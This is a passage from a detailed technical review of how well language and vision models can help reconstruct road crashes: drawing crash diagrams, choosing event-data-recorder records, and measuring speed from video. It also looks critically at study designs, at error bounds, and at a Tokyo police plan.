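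More reasoning does little to help with vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the strictest measure rose by 42.4 percentage points for mathematical tasks and by 3.1 for vision. In 40% of failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. On New York's form, an off-by-one error would turn a damaged front fender (4) into a damaged door (5), and the resulting diagram would still look reasonable.

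*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about images. Three people had to answer each question correctly before it could enter the test, and the researchers then removed questions that models already found easy. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the remaining 2,876 within three tries. It did well at tracing lines (84.0%) but solved only 56.5% of questions about relative orientation or a change of viewpoint. Drawing a crash diagram requires that skill, because "left front corner" is defined from the driver's seat, and on a plan with north at the top, the left side of a southbound car faces right. Because the easy questions were removed, the scores are a poor guide to how often a model would fail on ordinary images.

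In one example, a speech bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto", and all four models shown read it as "Grito", which would make sense in context. A model that makes the same kind of error on a handwritten police report could replace an officer's unusual entry with the usual one.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) similarly attributes 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models to perception, including errors about scale, facing direction and alignment, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, they mostly failed for the same reason, so a second model may well repeat the first one's misreading.

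Drawing has improved as well, from a low base. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested whether models could produce images that met exact requirements, such as a compass needle pointing at the setting sun. GPT-Image-1, from 2025, met every requirement in 5.2% of its images, and its successor GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 14.9%. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, reached 23.9%. The researchers picked prompts that they expected to defeat current models, so a plain crash diagram should be easier, though it also has several exact requirements that must all be met at once.

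Hu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them. This more than doubled the overall strict score, to 33.0, presumably because the language model worked out beforehand what the picture should contain. But on spatial and three-dimensional prompts, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. A clearer written account of a crash may therefore improve a diagram's labels and summary box more than the positions of the cars.

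### Painting the picture or filling in a form

In the Georgia study, the model read the report, inferred what had happened and drew the diagram. The alternative is to have the model fill in a short list of fields and let ordinary software draw the diagram from them.

In the invented crash, the older car hits the driver's side of a newer car turning left out of a side road. On New York's form, the older car would have code 2, the centre of the front, and the newer car code 11, the left side door. A model could return those two codes along with each car's road of approach and its manoeuvre. Software would reject any value outside the permitted list, and an analyst could check the remaining entries against the form. The drawing program would then place the cars on a stored plan of the junction, so the number of lanes would always be right. If the model returned 5 instead of 11, the program would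 show the impact on the wrong side of the newer car, but the analyst could trace the error to that code. If the model drew the diagram itself, the same mistake might appear as a car a few millimetres out of place, and nobody could tell whether the model had misread the code or drawn the car badly.

Agencies already have software that can draw crash diagrams. The University of California, Berkeley's Transportation Injury Mapping System draws collision diagrams from coded crash databases. Crash Magic, a commercial program, does much the same, and AASHTOWare Safety Intersection offers visualisation tools for engineers studying junctions. All three start from coded data, which Lu and colleagues suggest a language model could supply. They did not test this idea or compare their painted diagrams with the output of existing software.

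A third option, between these two, is for the model to write its own drawing program from scratch. In *GenOlympiad*, GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 this way, well ahead of every image generator, though its pictures were less attractive than those of GPT-Image-2.5. On spatial prompts it scored only 26.7. *Solving Is Not Drawing* (2026) gave models written solutions to olympiad geometry problems and asked them to produce matching diagrams in code. On average, only 36% of their programs ran. Failure to run is easy to notice, but a program that runs can still put a car in the wrong lane, and free-form code has no fixed list of values to check it against.

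### Evidence from simulated crashes

The best evidence on fixed fields comes from engineers who turn crash reports into simulations for testing self-driving cars. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works from the narratives and diagrams of the Crash Investigation Sampling System, the federal programme that also supplied the Chalmers narratives. The system has three stages, and the researchers narrowed the model's task in each.

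In the first stage, software cuts the sketch into small regions, such as a single road or one vehicle in its lane, and the model describes each region before it describes the whole. When the descriptions conflict, a fixed order of priority determines which one is used, with road identification taking precedence over lane counting. In the second stage, the model chooses a type of road layout and its settings, and software builds the road. In the third stage, the model assembles the crash from 42 predefined elements, such as a starting position or a lane change, with blanks for the numbers.

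Li and colleagues compared each stage with a model working without it:

| Stage | Test material | Measure | Without the stage | With the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the sketch (GPT-4o) | Synthetic single roads | Lane counts right | 4% | 36% |
| Reading the sketch (Claude 3.7) | Synthetic junctions, easier set | Lane counts right | 48% | 37% |
| Building the road | 100 real reports | Lane counts right | 41% | 50% |
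| Building the road | 100 real reports | Average error in number of roads | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Assembling the crash | 50 real reports | Simulation contains a crash | 8% | 92% |
| Assembling the crash | 50 real reports | Starting positions right relative to each other | under 20% | over 60% |

The fixed tools helped a lot with producing a simulation that runs and contains a crash, but much less with reading the reports. Even with them, the system got the lane counts right in only about half of the real reports, and cutting up the sketch made Claude 3.7 worse at junctions. The ordinary software also misread sketches by treating touching vehicle symbols as one object. These models are from the same generation as those in the Georgia study, so newer ones would probably count lanes better.

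The jump from 8% to 92% should be read with caution because the speeds and positions are chosen to produce a crash. After the model has chosen the elements, an optimisation program adjusts these values until the right vehicles come close enough to collide, the others stay clear and the events happen in the reported order. This suits a test of a self-driving car, which needs a plausible dangerous situation. But a reconstructionist needs to know how fast the cars were going, and many combinations of speeds would make the same two cars meet.

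Directions can easily go wrong in words too, as a small slip in the same paper shows. Li and colleagues also asked a language model who was at fault, and they present two of its answers as correct. In one, vehicle 1 is heading west and vehicle 2 is heading south. The answer puts vehicle 1 at fault for failing to give way to a vehicle on its right, "V2 from the south". But a vehicle heading south comes from the north, which is on a westbound driver's right. The answer is therefore defensible but rests on a wrong description of the scene, and a diagram drawn from that description would show vehicle 2 on the wrong side of the junction.

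*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) reports much higher accuracy with a small, cheap model. GPT-4o mini received the crash sketch, a written summary and the relevant traffic rules, and filled in a fixed list of fields, mostly by choosing from permitted values. It then checked its entries against the evidence. The pipeline used templates for straight roads, curves, crossroads and T-junctions to turn the result into a simulation. The fields describing the weather, time of day and road were 100% correct when compared with a hand-written reference for 50 crashes, and the fields describing the vehicles were 97% correct.

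That is far above GPT-4o's 42% at the roundabout, but much of the gap comes from what each team asked for. Safa and colleagues needed details such as a car going straight on a two-lane road with another car approaching from the opposite direction, and they had no field for the point of impact. Their summaries also come from a federal research programme on crash injuries, and the one they reprint explicitly states the number of lanes, the weather and each vehicle's direction. A model could fill in most of the form from that text without looking at the sketch. The remaining errors came partly from sketches with ambiguous arrows or hard-to-follow paths. Safa and colleagues write that a study like theirs should report how well its human annotators agreed, but they give a figure only for an earlier system.

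The software's way of filling in missing information would be dangerous in a crash diagram. A simulator can't run with missing values, so when a report omits the speed, the software enters 10 metres per second (36 km/h). When the report omits the direction the other vehicle came from, the software assumes it came from the opposite direction, because that is the riskiest case. These choices are sensible for testing a self-driving car, but in a diagram for a police or insurance file, an assumed direction would look the same as one the officer had recorded. Drawing software can create a similar problem by adding road markings that no surveyor measured.

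A drawing program for crash files would therefore need to accept "not stated" as a value and show it, for instance by leaving out the lane or marking a path as unknown. It would also need a reliable way to read the reports. If GPT-4o's wrong damage codes at the roundabout were mostly reading errors, better drawing software would still have shown damage on the wrong panel in about half of the diagrams. The form lets an analyst correct a wrong code before anything is drawn. This should take less time than the 15 to 30 minutes of drawing by hand, though none of these teams measured it.

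## Matching data recorder files to the first impact

The diagram systems mostly failed at reading pictures, but event data recorder (EDR) files consist of numbers, which software can pass to a language model as text. One crash can leave several records in the same car, covering nearly the same few seconds, and an analyst who picks the wrong one gets the wrong speed. Xu and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Toyota built a system that picks the record of the first impact and identifies the striking and struck vehicles. They report no errors in 4,155 runs, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds, mainly because the crash files they gave the system already contained much of the answer.

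### Why one crash leaves several records

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which contains the US rules for data recorders, defines an event as a crash or other physical occurrence that reaches the recorder's trigger threshold, or the deployment of a restraint that cannot be reset, such as an airbag. A car that has two impacts can therefore record two events.

Older events can stay in memory too. Under the US rule, which FindLaw reproduces, a recorder must lock the data from a crash that sets off the frontal airbags, so that nothing can overwrite it. The recorder also keeps up to two lesser events. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) describes a recorder that held two frontal events, a crash with a delta-v of 20 km/h and a 2 km/h knock from about 111,000 km earlier. The odometer readings make it easy to rule out the older event.

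Two impacts in the same crash are harder to separate. Suppose that in the invented crash, the side impact pushes the newer car into a lamp post 1.5 seconds later. If the recorder saves the five seconds before each trigger, the lamp-post record starts 3.5 seconds before the side impact, and those 3.5 seconds also appear in the side-impact record. The last 1.5 seconds of the lamp-post record were recorded after the older car had knocked the newer one off course. The collision has therefore affected the final speed in that record, so it can't be used as the speed at which the driver pulled out.

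The times in a record are also approximate. Time zero is the moment the recorder triggered, which may be slightly after the cars touched. The readings from before the crash are not synchronised with those from the crash. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the US rule, a reading labelled "one second before" may come from any time between 1.1 seconds before time zero and time zero. A car braking hard, at 0.7 g, loses about 25 km/h in a second, so the listed speed could be wrong by about that much if the reading was taken at time zero.

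In December 2024 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, extended the recording in newer cars from five seconds with two readings per second to 20 seconds with ten. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) then delayed the change, which will now phase in over four years from September 2028. The recordings of two impacts 1.5 seconds apart will then overlap for 18.5 of their 20 seconds, compared with 3.5 of five today. More frequent readings should make it easier to see when the first impact happened, but an analyst or a model will have 20 times as many numbers to read.

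### Six records from one car

Xu and colleagues work through one difficult crash, case 32548. Vehicle 2 was slowing down on a two-lane road, apparently to turn left, when Vehicle 3 rear-ended it at about 64 km/h. The impact swung Vehicle 2 to the left, where it hit the oncoming Vehicle 1. Vehicle 1 had no recorder data, Vehicle 3 had one record, and Vehicle 2 had six, numbered from newest to oldest.

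| Record | Recorder's description | Impact the database links it to | Vehicle 2 before time zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most recent event | Second (Vehicle 1) | Same as record 2 |
| 2 | 1st prior event | First (Vehicle 3) | Slows from 37 to 2 km/h, then jumps to 26 and reaches 31 |
| 3 | 2nd prior event | Second | Same as record 2 |
| 4 | 3rd prior event | Second | Same as record 2 |
| 5 | 4th prior event | First | Slows steadily to about 3 km/h, with the brake on at the end |
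| 6 | 5th prior event | Not related to this crash | Excluded |

The database links records 2 and 5 to the rear-end impact, but only record 5 fits. In record 2, the car goes from 2 to 26 km/h in half a second with nobody pressing the accelerator. That is about 1.4 g, far more than an ordinary car can produce, so something must have hit it. The rear-end impact therefore happened partway through record 2, more than a second before the recorder triggered, and the trigger was probably the collision with Vehicle 1.

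Choosing record 2 would badly misrepresent what the driver did. It ends with the car travelling at 31 km/h and the accelerator fully pressed, whereas record 5 ends with the car braking and almost stopped.

The wrong link came from the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), the federal database that also supplied the Chalmers crash narratives. A person makes these links. *Crash Investigation Sampling System 2021 Analytical User's Manual* (Radja, Noh and Zhang, 2022) defines the field as the impact that the data coder associated with the record. Technicians who can get the recorder file only as a PDF also type in the data by hand. Xu and colleagues do not know whether the error in case 32548 arose in the recorder or in the coding.

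For each event, CISS also stores the largest delta-v along the car's length. This can help with a crash like this one, because a rear impact pushes a car forwards and a frontal impact slows it down. In discussing the case, the researchers rely on speed, pedal and steering data.

### How the system works

Ordinary software first turns the database entries into two text documents. One describes the lanes, the damage and what each vehicle was doing before the crash, and lists the impacts in order. The other gives the recorder data reading by reading, and was 2,866 words long for case 32548.

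A vision-language model, Claude 3.7, then receives the scene description and the investigator's diagram and writes an account of the crash. Xu and colleagues chose it after trying several models on the diagrams, which contain a lot of distracting text. The other models tended to copy the text without working out where the vehicles were. The prompt instructs Claude to find the vehicles and likely collision points, reading dashed outlines as moving vehicles and solid outlines as stationary ones. Claude must then check its interpretation against the written data and follow the written data if the two conflict.

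A second model receives that account and the recorder document. The researchers tested three for this job: DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The prompt gives them five rules, which the researchers call "reasoning anchors":

1. Understand the account of the crash before looking at the recorder data.
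2. Discard irrelevant records, and allow for trigger delays that shift the timing.
3. If a vehicle has no recorder data, follow a set procedure and do not make assumptions.
4. Treat time zero as the moment the recorder triggered, which may differ from the moment of impact, and remember that the readings before and during the crash are not synchronised.
5. Expect several records of the same impact, and compare their timing and overlap to find the one closest to the first collision.

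The second rule's exclusion of records labeled "Related, unknown event" is questionable. The rationale is that these records are probably sensor faults, but the manual by Radja and colleagues has a separate code for events unrelated to the crash. Going by the wording of the two codes, a "related, unknown" record comes from the crash under investigation, but the coder could not tell which impact it belonged to, so it might well belong to the first.

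The model must answer in a fixed format that lists the struck vehicle, the striking vehicle, a record number for each, and its reasons. It can write "No Record" if a vehicle has no data, but it has no option for inconclusive records. If the data don't show whether record 2 or record 5 matches the first impact, for example, the model still has to name one. Coverage is therefore practically 100% by design.

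The published prompt is also carelessly worded in two places. It uses "most recent" to describe the record closest to the first collision, but in case 32548 the recorder's "most recent event" is the wrong one. The instruction for the striking vehicle refers to the record closest to the collision "from the Struck vehicle", which looks like a copying mistake. Evidently, neither error prevented the models from selecting the right records.

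### A perfect score

The test covered 277 crashes in which a driver ran into the back of a vehicle that was slowing down. In 238 of them, each impact matched a single record. In the other 39, at least one vehicle had several records for the same impact, and some of those records contained errors. Each of the three reasoning models handled every crash five times, for a total of 4,155 runs. The models got all four answers right in every run.

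Two researchers analysed the same crashes. They made no mistakes on the 238 simple ones. On the 39 hard ones, they gave 72 correct answers out of 78 (92.31%), an average of three misses each. They always identified the vehicles correctly and erred only in choosing the record. In case 32548, both chose record 2, presumably because of the database's link.

The system was also faster, taking 23 to 44 seconds per crash, depending on the reasoning model, while the researchers averaged about six and a half minutes on the hard cases. The system's time does not include anyone checking its answer.

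### What the crash files already contained

The text for case 32548 lists the first impact as contact between "Vehicle 2's back and Vehicle 3's front". In a rear-end crash, this means Vehicle 3 struck Vehicle 2, so it is unsurprising that both the researchers and the models identified the vehicles correctly.

The recorder document also includes the database's links between records and impacts, under a heading that describes them as "most crucial". For a simple crash, a model can find the first impact on the list and copy the number of the linked record. The reference answers for these crashes also came from CISS. A few lines of code that looked up the same link would probably have scored close to 100% on the 238 simple cases, so the models' scores on those cases provide little evidence about whether they can interpret recorder data.

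The 39 hard cases are a better test, though the links help there too. In case 32548, they cut the choice from six records to two, and picking the earlier of the two would have given the right answer without any analysis of the speeds. Xu and colleagues warn that records can be out of order, so this shortcut wouldn't always work. But they compared the system only with people. Comparing it with a simple rule would have shown how many of the 39 cases need reasoning.

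The models chose correctly between two records with the same label, where both researchers failed. One published answer correctly explains that record 2 should be rejected because the rise in speed fits a car that has already been hit.

The same answer less convincingly attributes the 75° steering angle at the end of record 5 to instability caused by the collision. The researchers think the driver was getting ready to turn left. They also found that repeated runs reached the same conclusion by different arguments, so a matching answer on a second run does not confirm the first run's explanation.

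The researchers' main account of record 5 has the car slowing from 37 to 2 km/h, but their appendix has it slowing from 24 to about 3 km/h and attributes the figures 37 and 2 to record 2. The choice of record 5 is valid under either account, but a reconstructionist who needed the car's approach speed would have to check the recorder file.

Police officers and insurers will often have less information. After a fresh crash, they may have a recorder download, some photographs and a police form, but no federal investigator will have listed the impacts in order or linked them to the records. Finding out how well the system handles such a file would require repeating the test without those links.

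Another weakness is that written data takes priority over the diagram. If a coder lists the impacts in the wrong order, the system will follow the list even when the diagram is correct. In case 32548, the coded text describes the second impact as front to front, but according to the appendix, Vehicle 1 hit Vehicle 2's right side. This conflict did no harm because the system only had to find the first impact.

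### Who decided the right answers

The two researchers who provided the human score for the 39 hard cases also set the reference answers, so their 92.31% measures how well their first answers matched their later ones. Before settling the final answers, they compared theirs with those of another LLM given the same prompts and rechecked any conflicts by hand.

In case 32548, both researchers had chosen record 2, so comparing their answers would have revealed no conflict. Presumably they looked again because the LLM gave a different answer. That improved the reference, but it also means that Xu and colleagues judged other LLMs against a standard that an LLM had helped to produce.

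If both researchers and the LLM had made the same mistake, nothing in the procedure would have exposed it. The wrong answer would have become the reference, and any model that repeated it would have scored full marks. An outside reconstructionist working from the original recorder files would have been a better check.

The researchers also say the test set consists of all their cases of this crash type, so any of these crashes they looked at while writing the five rules would also have been in the test. They did not train the models on crash data, but people can also fit a prompt to known examples.

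### Removing the five rules

In the revised version of the paper, Xu and colleagues reran the hard cases with and without the rules. Each condition had 1,170 runs, or ten per model per case.

With the rules in place, 4 of the 1,170 runs failed, an accuracy of 99.7%. All four failures came from one crash, case 31925. The paper also reports a perfect score for essentially the same system in its main test. The two results are compatible, because if case 31925 fails in 4 runs out of 30, there is about a one in nine chance that all 15 of its runs in the main test would succeed.

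Without the rules, accuracy fell to 96.5% according to the abstract, but the detailed results imply about 44 failed runs, which would make accuracy 96.2%. Errors occurred in all four answers, whereas with the rules they had all been in the same one.

That spread depends heavily on a single crash, case 21706, which accounted for all the errors about which vehicle struck which. Two of the three models never got the vehicles wrong, but the third did in half of its runs on that case. An analyst who ran the third model once on this crash would have had an even chance of getting a wrong answer, which would have looked just like a right one because the format was fixed.

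The rules clearly helped, cutting failures from about 44 to 4. But the researchers argue that the three models' identical results prove that the performance comes from the prompt design and not from the individual models. Their own test doesn't support this well. About 96% of runs succeeded without the rules, so most of the performance must come from something else, such as the models' general ability or the links in the input. The models' results also differed once the rules were removed.

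### How high the error rate could still be

A run of successes puts a limit on the true error rate. If a system fails on a share p of all cases, the chance that it gets n randomly chosen cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence bound. It is about 1.1% for the 277 crashes and about 7.4% for the 39 hard ones alone. The formula has to use the number of crashes, because repeating each crash 15 times shows whether the answer is stable but doesn't add new crashes to the sample. Using all 4,155 runs would wrongly give 0.07%.

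The figure for the 39 hard cases is more useful because the simple cases required little more than a lookup. However, that figure assumes no failures, and the later test found some. If case 31925 counts as a failure, the same method gives an upper limit of about 12% for the share of hard crashes that the system sometimes gets wrong.

Both limits assume a random sample, but the test did not use one. CISS covers only tow-away crashes, and Radja and colleagues state that it is not a simple random sample. It deliberately oversamples crashes with injuries and newer cars. In 2021, crashes that killed someone in a towed passenger vehicle made up 5.5% of the sample but only an estimated 0.6% of all the crashes it represents. Crashes in which the towed car was at least ten years old and nobody in it was hurt made up 6.0% of the sample but 25.1% of the total. Xu and colleagues then kept only one type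 of rear-end crash. The limits are therefore a rough guide to similar crashes in the same database, and how far they apply elsewhere is unknown.

The system's lead over the human analysts is also small in absolute terms. If a typical analyst missed three of the 39 cases and the system missed none, they disagreed on only those three. If the two were equally good, the system would still be right in all three disagreements one time in eight by chance.

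### From "superior" to "non-specialist"

In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues concluded that the system achieved "superior performance" compared with "traditional human expert methods". In the revised abstract, they compare the system with research analysts who had no specialised training in reconstruction, a much narrower claim that fits the evidence better. They now call the human score a benchmark for "non-specialist" interpretation. They expect that a certified reconstructionist who knows vehicle data systems well would be nearly perfect on these cases and might do better than the AI, though they did not test one.

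They also limit their conclusions to this type of rear-end crash and list side impacts, head-on collisions and pile-ups as untested. Identifying the striking vehicle is easiest when one car's front hits another's back. In a head-on crash, both cars hit front first, so the list of impacts no longer shows which one struck the other. Their tests also don't cover the invented crash, in which a turning car is hit in the side.

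## Measuring speed and movement from video and scene scans

If a security camera filmed the invented crash, investigators could use the footage to check the 83 km/h estimated from the older car's skid marks. A vision-language model (VLM) might describe the footage, for example by reporting that one car turned across the other's lane. Measuring speed is a separate task that requires converting positions in the image into metres and frames into seconds. The main tests of VLMs on crash video assess how well the models describe what happened, and one deliberately left out questions about speed.

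### From frames to a speed

The simplest calculation needs two marks on the road a known distance apart. If a car covers distance d in N frame intervals, and the camera records f frames per second, its average speed is

v = d × f / N

Suppose the older car passes two painted marks 20 m apart just before it brakes, and the camera records 15 frames per second. The front wheel first appears beyond the first mark in frame 412 and beyond the second in frame 425, 13 frames later. The speed is 20 × 15 / 13 = 23.1 m/s, or about 83 km/h.

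At that speed the car moves 1.5 m between frames, so the video doesn't capture the moment it crosses either mark. The true time could be from 12 to 14 intervals, which gives a speed of 77 to 90 km/h. An error of 20 cm in the distance widens this to 76 to 91 km/h, a wider range than the 79 to 88 km/h from the skid marks. If an analyst can use the wheel's position to estimate when it crossed each mark to within a quarter of a frame, the range narrows to about 79 to 87 km/h. Using marks further apart also narrows the range. Over 60 m and 39 intervals, timing alone leaves a range of 81 to 85 km/h, but this is an average speed and would not show any braking along the way.

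A wrong frame rate is more serious because it shifts the whole range of estimated speeds. Security cameras often record fewer frames per second in the dark. If this camera had dropped to 12.5 frames per second while the file still listed 15, the car's real speed would have been 69 km/h, with a range of about 66 to 73. The analyst would have reported 79 to 87 km/h, which does not overlap with the real range. Where the limit is 80 km/h, a driver well within it would probably appear to have been speeding. Larger mistakes are easier to spot. Treating the same footage as 25 frames per second gives 138 km/h, which most people would question.

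Analysts can avoid the problem by using the time stored with each frame, or by filming a running stopwatch with the same camera. A copy may not preserve the stored times, which is one risk of working from a screen recording, as some experts did in the fatal motorcycle case.

### Calibrating the camera

Cars don't always pass two convenient marks. The alternative is to calibrate the camera, which means working out which point on the road each point in the image shows. The analyst first corrects the distortion that makes straight kerbs look curved. For a fixed camera and a flat road, a 3 × 3 matrix H then converts an image position (u, v) into a road position (x, y):

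(x, y, 1) ∼ H (u, v, 1)

The sign ∼ means "equal apart from a scale factor", which leaves eight unknown numbers in H. Each point whose position is known both in the image and on the road supplies two equations, so four points are enough if no three lie on a line. Extra points show how well the calibration fits. A 3D scan of the street can supply dozens of points, even after the cars have gone, provided nobody has repainted or rebuilt the road since.

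The matrix works only for points on the road surface. If the camera is 6 m up and the software tracks a headlight 0.6 m above the ground, the calculation places the headlight where the line of sight through it meets the road. This stretches every distance by a factor of 6 / (6 − 0.6) = 1.11, so the 83 km/h becomes 92 km/h. Tracking the point where a tyre touches the road avoids this error. Measurements also become less precise farther from the camera, because one pixel covers nearly four times as much road lengthwise at 60 m as at 30 m.

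A dashcam moves with the car. Adam Cybanski, an aircraft accident investigator who began helping local police with traffic cases in 2015, works out the camera's path from how fixed objects shift between frames, a technique called matchmoving. He compared speeds extracted from dashcam video with high-performance GPS data. *Verification and Complement of EDR Speed Data* reports that speeds estimated from dashcam footage of real collisions closely matched those in the cars' EDRs. Video can therefore give accurate speeds when a specialist calibrates it.

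### How well models describe crash video

A model could save time before measurement begins by finding the crash in hours of footage. *When Language and Vision Meet Road Safety* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SeeUnsafe that does this. Detection software outlines and numbers each road user. The system splits the video into short clips, and a vision-language model (VLM) labels each clip as normal, a near miss or a collision, with a description and a reason. The system gives the whole video the most severe label of any clip, and the model then lists the numbers of the two road users involved.

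Zhang and colleagues use the most severe label because a majority vote would bury a two-second collision under minutes of normal traffic. That choice also multiplies false alarms. If the model wrongly flags a share q of normal clips, and its errors are independent, the chance of flagging a normal video of K clips is

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

If each clip independently has a 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 20 clips is about 33%. This may be acceptable for a search tool if somebody watches what it finds. SeeUnsafe also assumes that each event involves exactly two road users, which rules out pile-ups. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the Toyota Woven Traffic Safety dataset, which concentrates on pedestrians and vehicles, and report that it classified videos and located the road users effectively. They scored the written answers with another AI model, so those scores also depend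 on that model's accuracy.

*CrashSight* (Gan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models understand a crash that someone has already found. The test used 250 clips from roadside cameras, each about 5 to 70 seconds long, and 13,016 four-option multiple-choice questions. The team reserved a fifth of the clips for testing. They tested six models without further training, all from 2024 or 2025 and with at most eight billion parameters, and fine-tuned two of them on other clips. The table shows results for the best of the six, the best fine-tuned model and the majority answer of three human experts.

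| Question type | InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuned | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (road type, light, weather) | 72.4% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Parties involved | 58.1% | 63.2% | 94.7% |
| Crash mechanics | 61.1% | 68.7% | 93.8% |
| Fault | 71.3% | 83.9% | 94.5% |
| Outcome | 80.3% | 84.3% | 95.1% |
| Order of events | 85.7% | 76.2% | 94.8% |
| Questions with false or unanswerable premises | 82.2% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
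| All questions | 68.7% | 76.4% | 94.7% |

The models did worst on questions about who was involved, and next worst on how the vehicles collided. Both matter for measurement because an accurate speed is useless if it is assigned to the wrong car. The abstract attributes the errors to temporal and causal reasoning, but the paper's conclusion identifies visual perception as the main barrier, and the scores support the conclusion. The published error counts imply that the test included only about 21 questions on the order of events, so InternVL3's apparent lead on those questions comes down to two answers.

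After fine-tuning, Qwen identified the cause or the violation correctly more often than the mechanics of the crash. Gan and colleagues suggest that causes recur across the training examples. A model could therefore learn which explanation usually fits a type of scene without accurately detecting what happened in a particular crash. Fine-tuning did not change the part of the model that processes images. It cut Qwen's errors on the 1,962 test questions from 728 to 464, but introduced 117 errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly.

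The models would probably do worse at writing a report than at answering multiple-choice questions. To prepare the questions, Gan and colleagues had a much larger InternVL3 model write a description of each clip, which experts then corrected. Nearly 90% of the drafts needed substantial corrections in at least two of four areas: the identity of the road users, their positions and directions, the timing of the phases, and the causes. The experts often had to correct lanes and directions of approach, and models made similar errors in crash diagrams.

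Each model received four small frames per clip according to the description of the set-up, or eight according to the discussion of errors, which made the test harder because the impact could fall between two frames. A larger model with more frames would probably do better, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones tested. But perception still caused most of the mistakes that Kelly and colleagues found in recent models, so a higher overall score would not by itself show that a model had picked the right car.

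None of these scores measures speed estimation. Gan and colleagues removed questions about speed, treating it as something surveillance footage cannot show. That is reasonable for a handful of frames with no scale or frame times. A model simply asked how fast the car was going would have the same limited information, but it could still reply with a plausible number.

### Keeping the calculation in ordinary software

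A VLM can still help with measurement by proposing the inputs. In the invented crash, it might suggest which car to track, frames 412 and 425, and the two painted marks. Ordinary software would then take the distance from the scan and the times from the video file, and calculate the speed with a fixed formula. An opposing expert could open frame 412, decide that the wheel had not yet reached the mark, change the frame number and rerun the calculation.

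If the model only writes "about 83 km/h", nobody can check how it got that figure. It may have counted frames or given a speed typical of such a road, and, as with the recorder files, an explanation it writes afterwards would not show which. Current models can also write and run a measurement program themselves, which works just as well if they save the program and its inputs with the result. In either case, a wrong frame rate in the video file would still go undetected.

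### Combining video with recorder and GPS data

Other researchers leave language models out and combine several records through physics. An EDR stores speed but usually not position, while video shows position but needs calibration to give speed. *Study on a Method for Reconstructing Pre-Crash Situations* (2024) describes one way to join them. It calculates the car's path from the recorder's speed and yaw rate, which is how fast the car is turning, and then combines that path with dashcam video. For a short time step Δt, speed v and heading θ, the method amounts to

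x(new) = x + v cos θ · Δt
y(new) = y + v sin θ · Δt
θ(new) = θ + yaw rate · Δt

Small errors accumulate. If the yaw rate is off by half a degree per second, the estimated position of a car at 83 km/h will be about 2.5 m too far to one side after five seconds, which is most of a lane. Video can correct this if it shows where the car was. But the video and the yaw data must be synchronized, because at this speed a mismatch of 0.2 seconds shifts the car's estimated position by 4.6 m along the road.

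*Multisource data alignment and fusion for traffic accident reconstruction* (Cui, 2026) adds GPS and feeds all three records into a computer simulation. Cui, who works for Mercedes-Benz in China, reports a speed error of less than 1.0 km/h and a final position within 0.3 m of where the car actually stopped. The speed error is far smaller than the 8 km/h range from counting frames. However, the abstract doesn't give the number of "actual traffic accident cases" behind these results. It also puts the accuracy of "reproducing the accident process" above 95% without defining the measure.

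The abstract does not specify what reference Cui compared the speeds with. If it was the EDR speed, and the simulation had already used that speed as an input, close agreement mainly shows that the simulation followed its input. A test crash with separately measured speeds would avoid this problem. Cui also claims that simulation remains useful when some electronic records are invalid and there is plenty of physical evidence, but the figure of 1.0 km/h may not apply to such cases. One such case would be the older car in the invented crash, which left skid marks but has no recorder.

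### The Tokyo police plan

Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department plans to measure crash scenes on a screen instead of in the road. The news agency Jiji Press reported the plan on 4 November 2026, and Tuoi Tre News published the story in English as *Tokyo police to introduce AI-based accident reconstruction system* (2026). Tests are due to begin in June 2027 and full operation in January 2028. The police have included the cost in their budget request for the next fiscal year.

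Currently, officers investigating a fatal crash or a hit-and-run put the vehicles back where they were at the time of the crash and take measurements. This sometimes means restricting traffic for two to three hours, and sometimes takes more than 20 people. In the new system, AI would combine footage from nearby security cameras with 3D street data that an existing fleet of camera-equipped mapping vehicles already produces, so that investigators could read off speeds, distances and relative positions. Ziegler (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz soll in Japan Unfallhergänge aufklären*, also lists dashcams as a source of footage. The system would also replay the crash from above or from the viewpoint of a driver or pedestrian.

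Japanese police have used video in this way for years. The National Police Agency first issued a manual on dashcam evidence in 2008 and revised it in *ドライブレコーダー活用手引* (2019). According to the revised manual, one reason for relying more on video is that crashes leave fewer parts and marks at the scene because of modern cars and better roads.

The 3D street data could solve much of the calibration problem by supplying points with known positions for almost any camera in the city. It can't supply the camera's frame times, and a map made before the crash won't show skid marks or debris, so someone would still have to record those at the scene.

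The AI's role is unclear. It might only match video frames to the 3D map, which investigators could check by seeing whether the kerbs line up. It might also track the vehicles, or fill in movement that no camera recorded. A replay from the driver's seat could look equally convincing in each case. DeGeurin (2026), in *Tokyo police consider using AI to reconstruct traffic accidents*, writes that details "remain sparse" and warns that the system could fabricate data if it relies on generative AI. Courts are already dealing with AI-enhanced video.

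The Jiji story doesn't name a supplier or model or give an error range for the speeds. It also doesn't say whether the replays will mark which movements come from footage and which are estimates, or how the police will judge the tests in 2027. The most informative test would be to measure the same crashes on the road and on screen, and publish the differences.

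## How errors go unnoticed and how to check outputs against source records

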